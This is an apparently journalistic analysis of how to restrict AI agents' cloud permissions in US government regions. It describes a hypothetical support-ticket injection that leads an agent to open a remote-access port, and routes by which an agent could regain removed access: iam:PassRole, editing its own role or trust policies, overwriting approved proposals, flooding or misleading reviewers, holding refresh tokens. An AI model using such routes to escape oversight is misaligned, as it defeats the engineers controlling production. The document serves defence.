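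Agents in development share one identity per Foundry project, which Microsoft warns has a broader blast radius. Publishing an agent gives it a separate identity with none of the project's roles, so someone has to grant them again. That is a good time to leave out permissions the agent needed only for testing. Microsoft is also previewing a policy that administrators can turn on to warn an agent's owner after 60 days without activity and disable the agent's identity after 90.

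AWS's equivalent is part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents, and works with an organisation's existing login system. AWS says delegation lets an agent "inherit and operate within the permission boundaries of the invoking user". That meets only the first half of Garman's rule, which is that an agent's permissions can't exceed its operator's.

### What government customers can use

The details below describe what an agency could switch on in a government region in early December 2026. A provider's commercial documentation doesn't show this.

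| Provider | Agent platform for US government | Agent identity service there |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | AgentCore, in GovCloud (US-West) | available |
| Microsoft | Foundry Agent Service, in Azure Government | unconfirmed |
| Google | Gemini Enterprise, authorised at FedRAMP High and the Defense Department's Impact Level 4 | unconfirmed |

AWS (2026) announced AgentCore for GovCloud (US-West) in May. An undated AWS table lists AgentCore's identity and gateway components in that region, but not its Agent Registry or its Policy component, which checks agents' tool calls against an organisation's rules. The table has no column for GovCloud's eastern region. The six agencies recommend a registry of approved agents and a central decision on each request. GovCloud customers who follow this advice would have to build both themselves.

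Kiro, the coding agent in the Cost Explorer outage, is available in both GovCloud regions. According to Kiro's *AWS GovCloud Support*, users there must sign in through AWS's central login service and can't use a GitHub or personal account. This requirement controls who may use Kiro, but not which AWS credentials its commands take from an engineer's computer.

Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced Foundry's agent service for Azure Government on 9 September without mentioning agent identities. Foundry creates these identities automatically in the commercial cloud, so the government version may do so too. Microsoft describes Agent ID as available to all Entra customers, but its *Feature availability* list of Entra features for US government customers doesn't include Agent ID. The list does include Privileged Identity Management,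 which can give people a role for a limited time.

Some agent controls, including Conditional Access for agents, also need a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. In its launch notice, reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft Agent 365 becomes generally available (GA)*, Microsoft said it would give details of government licences later.

Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* tells agencies to put all resources in a folder configured for their compliance level. Each service is authorised separately, so approval of Gemini Enterprise doesn't establish that Agent Identity is covered. Until Google or Microsoft confirms in writing that its agent identity service is covered, an agency can give each agent an ordinary program identity with its own narrow roles, though the agency may have to build delegation itself.

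### Partitions, tenants and disconnected regions

AWS divides its cloud into partitions with separate identity systems. Resource names in the commercial partition begin with "arn:aws" and those in GovCloud with "arn:aws-us-gov". An identity in one partition can't take on a role in the other. An intruder with a role in an agency's commercial account therefore can't use it to enter the agency's GovCloud account, but legitimate work can't cross directly between the accounts either.

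Agencies sometimes want to reach from GovCloud into the commercial partition, because new AI models often arrive in commercial regions first. In one design that AWS recommends, a function in GovCloud calls a commercial model with an API key from the commercial account. The key is stored in GovCloud's secrets manager, where only that function can read it and software can replace it automatically. These are careful safeguards, but the agency is relying on a stored credential again because the partitions are separate. If both partitions trusted the same outside OpenID Connect issuer, the function could get a temporary credential in each, but the agency would have to operate and protect that issuer.

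Microsoft's government cloud has its own sign-in addresses and its own directories, called tenants. Microsoft's *Feature availability* states that GCC, the company's standard office service for government, uses the commercial version of Entra, while GCC High and the Defense Department's service use the government version. An agency on GCC may therefore have its staff accounts in a commercial tenant and its Azure Government servers under a government one. *Using Entra ID Public Commercial from M365 GCC* (2025) explains that an application in Azure Government can accept logins from either version, but administering the servers requires a government tenant.

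Agent identities can get tokens only in the tenant where they were created. An agent that reads tickets in the commercial tenant and changes servers in Azure Government would need two identities, and an administrator would have to disable both to stop it. Splitting the work between two agents might be safer, since the agent that reads text from outsiders would then have no access to the servers.

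Clouds for classified work have no connection to the internet. Microsoft's availability tables leave out its Secret and Top Secret clouds. Without that connection, the issuer, the token service and the public keys that verify signatures must all be inside the cloud, with no outside service to fall back on if the issuer fails. SPIFFE suits this fairly well because an organisation can run the whole system itself. The machines also need an accurate internal clock, since a server whose clock is ten minutes fast will treat a new statement that lasts five minutes as already expired.

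### From one broad role to four

The following example is hypothetical. A benefits agency has an agent that maintains the firewall and load balancers of its public portal in GovCloud. (A load balancer spreads visitors' requests across several servers.) The agent's role allows every operation in EC2, AWS's service for virtual servers and their disks, networks and firewalls. Load balancers have a separate API, so the role allows everything there too:

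```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["ec2:*", "elasticloadbalancing:*"],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The account contains 60 servers, 90 disks, 150 disk backups, 40 security groups and 6 load balancers. A security group is AWS's basic firewall, a list of permitted traffic that applies to every server or load balancer attached to it. The agent can change or delete all 346 resources, although only two of the security groups and two of the load balancers make up the portal's firewall and load balancers.

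The agency replaces this role with four narrower arrangements. The first is an observer role, which the agent uses to look for problems:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "ec2:DescribeSecurityGroups",
    "ec2:DescribeSecurityGroupRules",
    "elasticloadbalancing:DescribeLoadBalancers",
    "elasticloadbalancing:DescribeTargetHealth"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

AWS can't restrict these calls to particular resources, so the observer can read, but not change, the settings of all 40 security groups and 6 load balancers, including those that belong to other services.

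When the agent finds something to fix, it switches to a proposer role, which can only add files to one storage folder:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:PutObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws-us-gov:s3:::portal-changes/proposed/*"
}
```

Each file describes one change, such as allowing traffic from a payment company's new address on port 443. An engineer reviews it in a system that the agent can't write to. After approval, a pipeline, which is an automated program that tests and applies changes, takes on the applier role. That role's permissions cover the portal's four resources:

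```json
[
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": [
      "ec2:AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress",
      "ec2:RevokeSecurityGroupIngress"
    ],
    "Resource": [
      "arn:aws-us-gov:ec2:us-gov-west-1:111122223333:security-group/sg-1a2b3c4d",
      "arn:aws-us-gov:ec2:us-gov-west-1:111122223333:security-group/sg-5e6f7a8b"
    ]
  },
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "elasticloadbalancing:ModifyLoadBalancerAttributes",
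    "Resource": "arn:aws-us-gov:elasticloadbalancing:us-gov-west-1:111122223333:loadbalancer/app/portal-*/*"
  }
]
```

A separate trust policy determines who can take on the role. Here it accepts only a signed statement from the pipeline's identity service, and only for the reviewed main version of the pipeline's code:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
    "Federated": "arn:aws-us-gov:iam::111122223333:oidc-provider/pipeline.benefits.example"
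  },
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "pipeline.benefits.example:aud": "portal-applier",
      "pipeline.benefits.example:sub": "portal-network:main"
    }
  }
}
```

For the payment company's change, the pipeline requests a 15-minute session and passes a session policy that names one operation and one security group:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
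  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress",
    "Resource": "arn:aws-us-gov:ec2:us-gov-west-1:111122223333:security-group/sg-1a2b3c4d"
  }]
}
```

The session can add rules to one group but can't remove any, and it can't touch the load balancers.

The emergency role is for break-glass access, which relaxes the normal approval rules and is reviewed afterwards. It keeps the old permissions, but only named engineers can assume it, with a second login factor and for at most an hour. Each use sets off an alert. The engineers should use it only on computers where no coding agent runs.

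| Role | Who uses it | Resources it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Original role | agent | 346 |
| Observer | agent | 0 |
| Proposer | agent | 0, but it can add files to one folder |
| Applier, no session policy | pipeline | 4 |
| Applier, with session policy | pipeline | 1 |
| Emergency | named engineers | 346 |

Suppose an outsider uses a support ticket to persuade the agent to open a remote-access port. The original role would have let the agent open it within seconds, but under the split roles the agent can only write a proposal, which gives a reviewer a chance to ask why a benefits portal needs remote access from an unknown address.

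Because of the split, a change that took the agent seconds now has to wait for an engineer, possibly overnight, while the payment company's requests fail. The agency could let the pipeline apply some changes without review, such as removing a rule that the agent added an hour earlier, but each exception gives the agent back some power over production.

### Permissions that undo the split

Some permissions look minor but let an agent regain most of the access the agency removed. A common example is permission to pass a role to a new server. Anyone who can start a server, attach a powerful role to it and choose its start-up script can run commands with that role's permissions. AWS requires a separate permission, `iam:PassRole`, to attach the role, and the original EC2 policy doesn't include it. Teams often add it when a server fails to launch, and they may allow it for every role in the account.

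The original role could also get around its limits by replacing an existing server's start-up script, which let it run commands under that server's role. The figure of 346 is therefore a minimum. If one of the 60 servers could read the benefits database, the agent probably could have too.

Editing policies is a more direct way for an agent to gain access. It could use `iam:PutRolePolicy` to add permissions to its own role, or `iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy` to add itself to the applier's trust policy and skip the pipeline. In Microsoft's system, Compass Security found that a blueprint's owners, and anyone with the AI Administrator role, could add a credential to the blueprint and then act as its agents. An agency should treat those people as administrators of everything the agents can do.

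Permission to read secrets is easy to miss because reading a secret doesn't modify anything. Many "read-only" roles include it, but an agent that reads a database password can use it to change the data without a cloud role that permits changes. Engineers also often put passwords in servers' start-up scripts, outside the secrets manager, and the AWS wildcard `ec2:Describe*` allows a call that returns those scripts. The observer role therefore lists its four permitted calls individually.

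Some teams keep the pipeline's instructions in the same repository as the proposed changes, so an agent with write access could delete the approval step or add a command that runs under the applier role. The agency needs to keep those instructions where only its engineers can edit them. The trust policy also needs to limit which versions of the code can get the applier role. Otherwise, an agent that could create a draft version might get the role before anyone reviewed the draft.

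The proposals need similar protection. Permission to add a file to AWS storage also allows an agent to replace one, so it could submit a harmless change, wait for approval and then overwrite it. The storage service can keep every version of a file, so the engineer should approve a particular version and the pipeline should fetch only that version.

Many OAuth systems issue a refresh token alongside the access token, and a program can use it to get new access tokens for weeks or months. An agent that keeps a refresh token therefore has standing access, even if each access token lasts only an hour. A separate service can hold the refresh token and revoke it when the job ends.

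The agency can block most of these routes with explicit denials in the organisation's control policy, which apply even if someone later widens the agent's roles. It could bar the agent's two roles from making any IAM changes, reading any secrets or starting servers. It would have to protect the pipeline's code and the refresh tokens separately, because IAM controls neither.

### What a role can't limit

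A hijacked agent can still misuse the access that remains. As an observer, it could send the portal's firewall settings to an outsider if it can communicate with one. As a proposer, it could submit hundreds of changes to wear reviewers down, or describe a dangerous change as routine. Reviewers should see the exact rule the pipeline will apply, and a comparison with the current one, before they read the agent's explanation.

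A more basic weakness is that IAM can't limit the applier role's permissions narrowly enough. It can limit `ec2:AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress` to one security group but not to a port or outside address, so the session for the payment company's change could open every port in that group to the whole internet. The load balancer permission also allows too much. The same operation changes the idle timeout, turns off access logs and removes deletion protection, and a policy can't allow one of these without the others.

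Counting resources also understates what a single change can do. If the security group is attached to 20 servers, a bad rule exposes all 20. If the session could also remove rules, deleting one might cut off everyone who uses the portal.

AWS offers finer conditions for some operations. For example, a policy can restrict which size of server someone may start. Where no such condition exists, the pipeline itself has to compare the port and address in its request with the version the engineer approved, and stop if they differ. It could also refuse any rule that opens a port other than 443. IAM would not catch a mistake in the code for these checks, so the agency should review changes to that code at least as carefully as changes to the applier role.

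## The Distributed Trust Framework: permission derived from an approved proof

The benefits agency's pipeline limits each session to one operation on one resource. Someone still has to write that session policy, or the code that generates it, and the engineer who approves the change may never see the policy. The official guidance gives no method for this step. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026), published in May, proposes the Distributed Trust Framework (DTF), in which software computes the permission for each change from the record the approval is based on. The result is a proof-derived identity, a temporary credential for one approved change. "Proof" here means a structured record, not a mathematical proof.

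DTF assumes that agents can't call the cloud platform directly, so it needs another system underneath to intercept their requests. That system is OpenKedge, a protocol He and Yu had published earlier.

### OpenKedge: proposals instead of API calls

To delete a server under OpenKedge, an agent submits an intent proposal, a structured statement of the intended result. The software collects current facts about the server, such as which systems depend on it and how much traffic it receives, and checks the proposal against written policies. It then approves the proposal, rejects it or escalates it to a person.

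Approval produces an execution contract that specifies the permitted action, the resource and an expiry time. OpenKedge then requests a temporary credential from AWS STS with a session policy that matches the contract. An agent caught in a destructive loop can damage only the resource in the contract.

Agents and people may propose conflicting changes at the same time. He and Yu's system ranks such proposals by a weighted sum of the proposer's authority and trust score, refuses those that are too old, and escalates ties. One sample rule stops an agent from changing a business's operating status within an hour of a human operator's update, but only if the agent's trust score is below 0.8. Under that rule alone, an agent with a score of 0.8 or higher could reverse the operator's decision within minutes, which a government department may not want.

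He and Yu assume that attackers will hijack the agent's reasoning, and they rely on the contract to limit the damage. In simulated tests, OpenKedge refused to terminate a server that other systems needed or to cut a cluster's capacity at peak traffic. Both refusals depended on policies that a person had written in advance, and He and Yu acknowledge that this requires someone to foresee the danger.

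### The Justification Proof

A policy engine that approves a proposal and issues a credential by itself is a single point of failure. An auditor may also struggle to establish later exactly what it approved. DTF therefore puts a fixed document, the Justification Proof, between the proposal and the credential. The proof has five fields, shown here with hypothetical values for terminating a server.

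| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change | the operation and its target | terminate server i-0a1b2c3d |
| Context | the facts behind the decision | portal team owns it; no dependent systems, traffic, protection tag or open incident |
| Policy | the rules applied, with their versions | rules for destructive actions, version 12 |
| Risk | the risk class and the approval it requires | high |
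| Boundary | the most that a credential may allow | terminate this server within five minutes, if it has no traffic |

The boundary covers actions, resources, time and obligations. An obligation is a condition that must still hold when the change happens. In this example, the condition is that there is no traffic.

Software builds the proof by converting the request into a standard form, attaching the context, applying the policies and deriving the boundary. The agent's reasoning is not part of the record, so a hijacked agent can't win approval by describing a dangerous change as routine, as it might with a tired human reviewer. It still chooses what to propose, though. He and Yu also require the proof to state every assumption that matters to the decision, so an auditor can judge it later without knowing how the model arrived at its proposal.

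### Seven evaluators and three outcomes

Evaluators are separate programs that read the same proof. Each returns a signed vote to approve, reject or abstain, along with any objections. He and Yu's prototype has seven evaluators in five classes. Two check policies, two check dependencies, one assesses risk, one simulates the effects and one refers the proof to a person. Each vote includes a hash of the proof, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the proof, so nobody can attach the vote to a different one.

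A coordinator counts the votes and applies this rule:

- It rejects the change if an evaluator with a veto rejects it, or if the number of rejections reaches a set limit.
- It approves the change if neither has happened and the approvals reach the quorum.
- It escalates the change in every other case.

A low-risk change needs approval from three of the seven evaluators, representing at least two classes, and a high-risk change needs approval from four, representing at least three classes. For protected resources, the dependency evaluators and the human evaluator also have a veto.

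Three out of seven is less than half, and He and Yu don't say how many rejections block a change. Suppose the agent wants to terminate an unprotected server that another system uses. Both dependency evaluators reject the proof, but the two policy evaluators, the risk evaluator and the simulation approve it, which makes four approvals from three classes. Two rejections may be enough to block the termination, but if it takes three, the server is terminated even though both evaluators that specialise in dependencies rejected the proof. An agency could prevent this by giving the dependency evaluators a veto over all deletions.

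The coordinator also rejects malformed votes and escalates when a required class of evaluator is missing. In an emergency the quorum can change, but the proof, the narrow credential and the record remain mandatory.

### The limit on the credential

Once the coordinator approves a change, a broker turns the proof's boundary into a temporary credential, which He and Yu call an Execution Identity. It must satisfy the central condition of the design:

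**Scope(EI) ⪯ B**

EI is the Execution Identity, Scope(EI) is everything it allows, and B is the boundary in the proof. The symbol ⪯ means "no broader than", and it applies to each part of the boundary separately. The credential may cover only actions and resources that the boundary includes, must expire no later than the boundary does, and must carry every obligation in the boundary. A credential that lasts one minute but covers two servers fails if the boundary includes only one, because a shorter life can't make up for an extra resource. The broker may issue a credential narrower than the boundary permits.

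This condition compares the credential with the boundary, not with the task. If a faulty policy produces a boundary of 50 servers for a job that involves only one, a credential for all 50 still meets the condition.

The platform must also be able to enforce each limit. As the payment company's firewall change showed, IAM can restrict a session to one security group but not to one port. When the platform can't enforce a limit, He and Yu require the broker to add its own check or refuse to issue credentials for that type of change.

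### One termination, from request to record

Suppose the benefits agency's maintenance agent finds a server that seems to be unused, and proposes to terminate it.

1. A gateway looks up the server's nickname, finds its ID and writes the request in standard form.
2. Another service gathers the context. In the prototype this typically takes nine simultaneous reads and less than 20 milliseconds. It then applies the policies and completes the proof, with a five-minute limit and the obligation that the server has no active traffic.
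3. The evaluators vote. Because the change is high-risk, it needs four approvals.
4. The broker requests an STS session and passes a policy derived from the boundary.
5. Immediately before the call, the broker checks the traffic again. If visitors have started to use the server, it refuses, even if all seven evaluators approved.
6. The broker sends the call, and an evidence store records the outcome.

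The session policy for step 4 might look like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:TerminateInstances",
    "Resource": "arn:aws-us-gov:ec2:us-gov-west-1:111122223333:instance/i-0a1b2c3d",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": { "aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-01T10:05:00Z" }
    }
  }]
}
```

The traffic check in step 5 guards against a fault that contributed to AWS's long outage in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program confirmed that its plan for the database service's network addresses was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays. Before it applied the plan, another program installed a newer one. The delayed program overwrote that newer plan, and a clean-up job then deleted the old plan, which left the service with no addresses in the affected region.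 The original check had been correct but was out of date by the time the program made the change. DTF's second check shortens the gap between check and change to a moment, but traffic could still start before the call.

The Evidence Chain records all this by linking the proposal, context, policies, proof, votes, voting rules, decision, credential, attempted change and outcome. If the store works as intended, nobody can edit an entry. AWS's ordinary log would show that a role terminated the server, but not why anyone allowed it. DTF also records the changes it refuses. The median record is 11.2 kilobytes, so an agency that makes 1,000 changes a day would store roughly four gigabytes a year.

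### Results on 10,000 synthetic changes

He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 synthetic changes in a simulated cloud deployment: 3,500 terminations, 4,500 configuration changes during partial failures and 2,000 emergency requests. They made 2,400 of these unsafe. The context lacked a dependency in 900 cases and was out of date in 650. Another 350 targeted protected resources, 300 tried to exceed the approval after it was granted, and 200 involved malformed output from an evaluator.

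They ran the same changes through two simpler arrangements. In one, the agent had a broad role with standing permissions and ordinary logs. In the other, software checked each request against policies first, but the same broad role carried it out.

| Measure | DTF | Policy check with broad role | Broad role alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe changes blocked or escalated | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Attempts to exceed the approval refused | 100% | 0% | 0% |
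| Average resources a credential could change | 1 | 450 | 450 |
| Decisions that auditors could reconstruct | 99.9% | 58.7% | 23.0% |

DTF took an average of 58.3 milliseconds to reach a decision and issue a credential, and 99% of decisions took no more than 171.3 milliseconds. That is a small delay for an operation such as deleting a server.

In ablation tests, He and Yu removed one part of the design at a time. With one evaluator in place of the vote, 61 of the 200 cases with malformed output would have gone ahead. Without the Execution Identity, all 300 attempts to exceed an approval became possible, because the broad role remained. Without the Evidence Chain, auditors could reconstruct only 52.1% of decisions.

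### How much the tests show

The designers chose and injected the failures, so the 100% figure shows that the software enforced its rules against dangers they had anticipated. He and Yu describe the experiment as a validation of the mechanism under controlled conditions and say it doesn't establish that the policies would be right in the real world. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), a companion paper, also tests OpenKedge on 10,000 simulated operations, 2,500 of them unsafe, so it doesn't provide evidence from a live system either.

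A system that refused every request would also block 100% of unsafe changes. He and Yu say that DTF processed all 2,000 emergency requests, but they don't report how many of the other acceptable changes it blocked or escalated. They also don't separate blocked changes from escalated ones, which matters because an agency's staff have to deal with each escalation.

The comparison with standing roles overstates DTF's benefit. A role that can change 450 resources is a realistic example of bad practice, but a well-designed narrow role would have been a fairer baseline. The benefits agency's applier role could change four resources, and a session policy reduced that to one without a proof or a vote. The session policy therefore accounts for most of DTF's improvement on this measure. It would also have stopped attempts to use an approval for a different action or resource.

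The results for the policy check are hard to reconcile. It let 336 unsafe changes through, which He and Yu blame on outdated or missing context, but it also refused none of the 300 attempts to exceed an approval. He and Yu don't make clear whether the 336 include those attempts. If the 300 are included, only 36 other unsafe changes got past the check, and adding narrow sessions to an ordinary policy check would have raised its score from 86% to about 98.5%. If the 300 were counted separately, the check missed about a fifth of the 1,550 cases with bad context, and DTF's advantage is much larger.

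The first ablation is weak evidence for voting. A program that checks the format of each evaluator's output could catch malformed results without six more evaluators. A better test would give all the evaluators well-formed but misleading proofs and count how often the vote of seven did better than the best single evaluator.

He and Yu left human approval out of the latency comparison because it takes minutes. In the experiment, 99% of evaluator rounds finished within 79.4 milliseconds, too fast for a person to have read the proof. But an agency that follows the six national agencies' advice would have to wait for a person to approve a high-impact change, and the context could be hours old by then. DTF refuses stale proofs, so the system might have to build a new one and request approval again.

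### Session limits and a retired ledger

He and Yu report median credential lifetimes of 300 seconds for destructive actions and 120 seconds for emergency ones. But AWS sets a minimum of 900 seconds for role sessions, so the underlying credential remains valid for another 600 or 780 seconds. The DTF broker refuses calls made after the shorter lifetime ends.

That protection depends on requests going through the broker. If somebody copies the credential and uses it elsewhere, AWS may accept it for the full 15 minutes. The cut-off time in the example policy above would prevent this, because IAM checks the time of each request. The traffic check would still be skipped, because only the broker performs it.

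AWS also limits session policies to 2,048 characters, and the largest policy in He and Yu's tests was already close to that, at about 1.8 kilobytes. A policy that listed GovCloud servers one by one would run out of space after about two dozen. An agency would have to split larger changes into several sessions, or identify the servers by a shared tag and make sure that agents can't change the tags.

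He and Yu say the prototype stores its evidence records in Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB), which kept an unalterable history of its entries. AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* gives 31 July 2025 as the date QLDB ended, more than nine months before the DTF paper appeared, so nobody can build the system on it now. He and Yu don't say when they ran their tests. The experiment may predate the shutdown, or the description may not match what they used.

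AWS's *Replace Amazon QLDB with Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL for audit use cases* suggests an ordinary database as a substitute but warns that it keeps no permanent, immutable record. Users with the right permissions can alter its audit tables. AWS recommends a separate audit database, or a log service where a policy can prohibit deletion.

DTF doesn't depend on the choice of ledger, and He and Yu accept other methods. An agency could include a hash of each entry in the next one, so that any later edit breaks the sequence, and store copies in a separate account where neither the agent nor the broker can delete them.

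### A faithful record of a wrong fact

DTF's rules govern how a recorded fact leads to a permission, so they can all be satisfied even when the fact is wrong. Suppose the benefits agency runs a payment job on the last day of each month, and the inventory doesn't link that job to the server it uses. On the 12th, the agent proposes to terminate the server. According to the proof, the server has no dependent systems and no traffic. The evaluators approve, the broker issues a credential for only that server, and the second check also finds no traffic. The agent terminates the server, and the payments fail on the 31st even though the Evidence Chain is complete.

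The second check repeats the same wrong test, so it can detect a server that has become busy since the vote, but not one that is idle until the end of each month.

Google had an outage of this type in December 2020, with no AI agent involved. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*, Google was moving its user identity service to a new system for allocating resources, but parts of the old system still in place reported the service's usage as zero. Once a grace period ended, automation reduced the service's allocation to match. Google could no longer confirm who its users were, and Gmail, YouTube and other services failed for 47 minutes. Google had safety checks against unintended changes, but none covered a reported load of zero for a single service.

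A Justification Proof for that change would have accurately recorded the monitoring system's reading of zero usage. Even with the narrowest possible boundary, the change would still have caused the outage. He and Yu acknowledge that a proof may "faithfully encode the wrong basis for authorization". The record would help investigators find the false reading afterwards, but preventing the outage would have required a rule that treats zero usage of a major service as suspicious, or an evaluator that took its own measurement.

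### Seven votes on the same facts

The seven evaluators in DTF all work from one proof, which weakens their protection against a false reading. If the proof omits the monthly payment job, none of the evaluators will see the job there. He and Yu recognise that a group protects less than its size suggests when its members share a data source or a blind spot.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each evaluator wrongly approves 5% of unsafe changes when the proof is accurate, independently of the others. The chance that at least four of seven evaluators wrongly approve the same change is about one in 5,000. Now suppose that the proofs for 1% of unsafe changes contain an error that misleads every evaluator. One unsafe change in 100 then gets through because of these errors, about 50 times the rate from independent mistakes, and adding ten more evaluators wouldn't reduce it.

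Statisticians estimate the loss with a formula for the effective number of independent votes:

**n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

Here n is the number of evaluators and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Seven evaluators count as seven if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ for language models that judge other models' work. It averaged 0.21 among ten judges based on five openly available models, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Among three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the correlation was 0.56. Those three were far more accurate, but they often made the same errors. Seven evaluators with correlations between 0.21 and 0.56 would be worth between 3.1 and 1.6 independent ones.

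*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result with nine models from seven companies. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Better methods of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

He and Yu don't say whether any of their evaluators uses a language model, so these figures may not apply to them. But conventional programs can also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training may misread a specification in the same way, so an ambiguous policy could lead to the same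 error in separately written evaluators.

Giving evaluators different sources of information would help more than adding votes. One dependency evaluator could read the inventory, and another could examine several months of network logs, where last month's payment job would appear. The agency could also replay past changes that caused outages and count how often its evaluators wrongly approve the same change. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar check for language-model judges, using a small set of examples with trusted answers.

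### Would an ordinary reviewed pipeline do as well?

An agency could arguably get most of these benefits from a second person's approval, a fixed pipeline and narrow sessions. Google has worked in a broadly similar way for years. Its staff reach production services through safe proxies, tools that run only a defined set of commands (Google, 2024). Risky commands, such as deleting data, need another authorised person's approval. Staff who need more access request temporary membership of a role, typically for less than a day.

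Some evidence that this works comes from Google, which estimates that about 13% of the outages it evaluated could have been prevented or made less severe by its programme of replacing direct human changes with automation, software checks and audited emergency access. This is the company's own estimate and doesn't concern AI agents, but unlike DTF's results, it is based on real outages. Google also lists the drawbacks of its proxies: maintenance, mistakes in their policies, and the risk that everything stops if a proxy fails. DTF has all of these drawbacks, and an agency would have to maintain the evaluators as well.

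The best argument for DTF is that approvals in an ordinary pipeline often permit more than they appear to. A sample policy published by Google lets an administrator run a cluster management tool with any parameters once a lead approves the command. Temporary membership of a role covers everything the role allows until the membership expires, and Amazon's peer review of production access has the same weakness. DTF ties each approval to one change and computes the credential from it. Two engineers who start from the same proof and policies should get the same permission, which neither AC-6 nor the six agencies' advice can ensure. DTF also checks the live system's state when it decides and again just before the change, while a human reviewer may see only the proposed text.

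The number of changes also matters. If an agent makes 1,000 changes a day and each takes two minutes to review, the agency needs more than 33 hours of reviewers' time a day.

Most of DTF's benefits don't require evaluators to vote, though. An agency could have its existing pipeline generate each session policy from the exact file an engineer approved, check the live system immediately before the change, and store the approval, context and outcome in one record. For an agency that makes a few dozen changes a day, this is probably the better choice. Automated evaluators become more useful when there are too many low-risk changes for people to review. Even then, the agency should check that the evaluators draw on different sources before it relies on having several of them.

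He and Yu develop the design further in two papers. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) adds a signed certificate for each approval and a check, just before execution, that nobody has revoked it and that the system hasn't changed. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) focuses on the service that verifies these certificates and makes the changes. That service matters in an ordinary pipeline too, because a session policy can only narrow an existing role, so there must be a broader role behind every one-server credential. An agent that can reach that role, or find an old key like the one at PocketOS, can skip the proof and the votes.

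## The Sovereign Execution Broker: one service holds the power to change production

He and Yu's approval certificate records that a change passed its checks, but AWS doesn't require that certificate before it opens a firewall port. An agent whose own role can edit the firewall can therefore skip the approval.

He and Yu's *Sovereign Execution Broker*, published in June 2026, addresses this gap by removing the agent's power to change production. The agent can still observe production and propose changes. A broker, a separate service with no language model, checks the certificate, obtains a temporary credential, makes the change and records the result. It works the same way whether an engineer or a set of automated evaluators approved the change.

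The broker has wide powers and acts on other programs' requests, so it could become a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler. The certificate guards against this by naming the one operation for which the broker may use its powers. The certificate resembles the capabilities that Hardy recommended, except that an agent can't use it unless the broker accepts it.

### Eight checks before a change

A certificate contains the approved change, the state of the system at the time of approval, a validity period, the version of the policy in force, a revocation number and a nonce (a value the broker accepts only once). When the agent asks for the change, the broker runs eight checks, and all must pass.

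| Check | What the broker compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | the certificate with the approval service's public key | the agent wrote the certificate itself |
| Match | the request with the approved change | the approval covers port 443 and the request opens port 22 |
| Validity time | the current time with the certificate's validity period | the request arrives a day late |
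| Policy version | the version used for the approval with the current one | the security team has since changed the firewall rules it allows |
| Revocation | the certificate's revocation number with the current one | someone raised the number after a break-in |
| Drift | the recorded state with the live state | another program has edited the same security group |
| Replay | the nonce with those already used | the agent submits one certificate twice |
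| Enforceability | each limit with what the platform or a proxy can enforce | nothing can check the port |

The benefits agency's pipeline already does some of this, because it fetches one approved version of a file and compares its request with that version. The revocation, drift and replay checks would be new.

To prevent replays, the broker stores the request's nonce in its database before it obtains a credential. The database refuses duplicates, so two copies of a request can't both succeed, even if they arrive together. If the attempt then fails, the agent needs a new approval unless the broker can prove that it never attempted the change. At an agency where people approve changes, a brief network fault could mean another wait for a reviewer.

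Unused certificates can only be revoked all together, by raising the one system-wide number that the broker checks them against. This is useful during a break-in, but an agency that wants to cancel one mistaken approval while 40 others are pending would have to approve those 40 again. Publishing a new policy version also revokes every unused certificate.

The broker signs a record of every attempted change and every refusal, including which check failed. He and Yu keep these records in an ordinary PostgreSQL database and assume that nobody can remove entries. A signature reveals an edited record but not a missing one, so the agency would still need protected copies in a separate account.

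### Opening port 443 to one address range

In He and Yu's main example, an agent wants to let computers in 10.0.0.0/16, a range of 65,536 internal addresses, reach a new service on port 443. The approval service checks the request against the firewall policy and signs a certificate. If someone shuts down that part of the network before the change happens, the drift check fails and the broker refuses the change. Otherwise, the broker requests an AWS session for it.

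As with the payment company's change, the session policy can't express the whole approval. According to AWS's *Can I do that with policy?*, this is because AWS leaves the port, protocol and address range out of the request context when a caller adds a firewall rule.

| Limit in the approval | Can AWS policy enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Only add inbound rules | yes |
| Only this security group | yes |
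| Only before 10:05 | yes |
| Only TCP, the protocol web traffic normally uses | no |
| Only port 443 | no |
| Only 10.0.0.0/16 | no |

For limits like the last three, AWS suggests detecting violations after they happen. An automated check can flag a rule that opens remote access to everyone, and a small program can then remove it. But the port stays open until that program runs, and an intruder may get in before then.

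He and Yu instead put a proxy between the agent and AWS. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which compares the port and range with the approved change and forwards the request only if they match. The proxy uses the temporary credential itself, so the agent never sees it.

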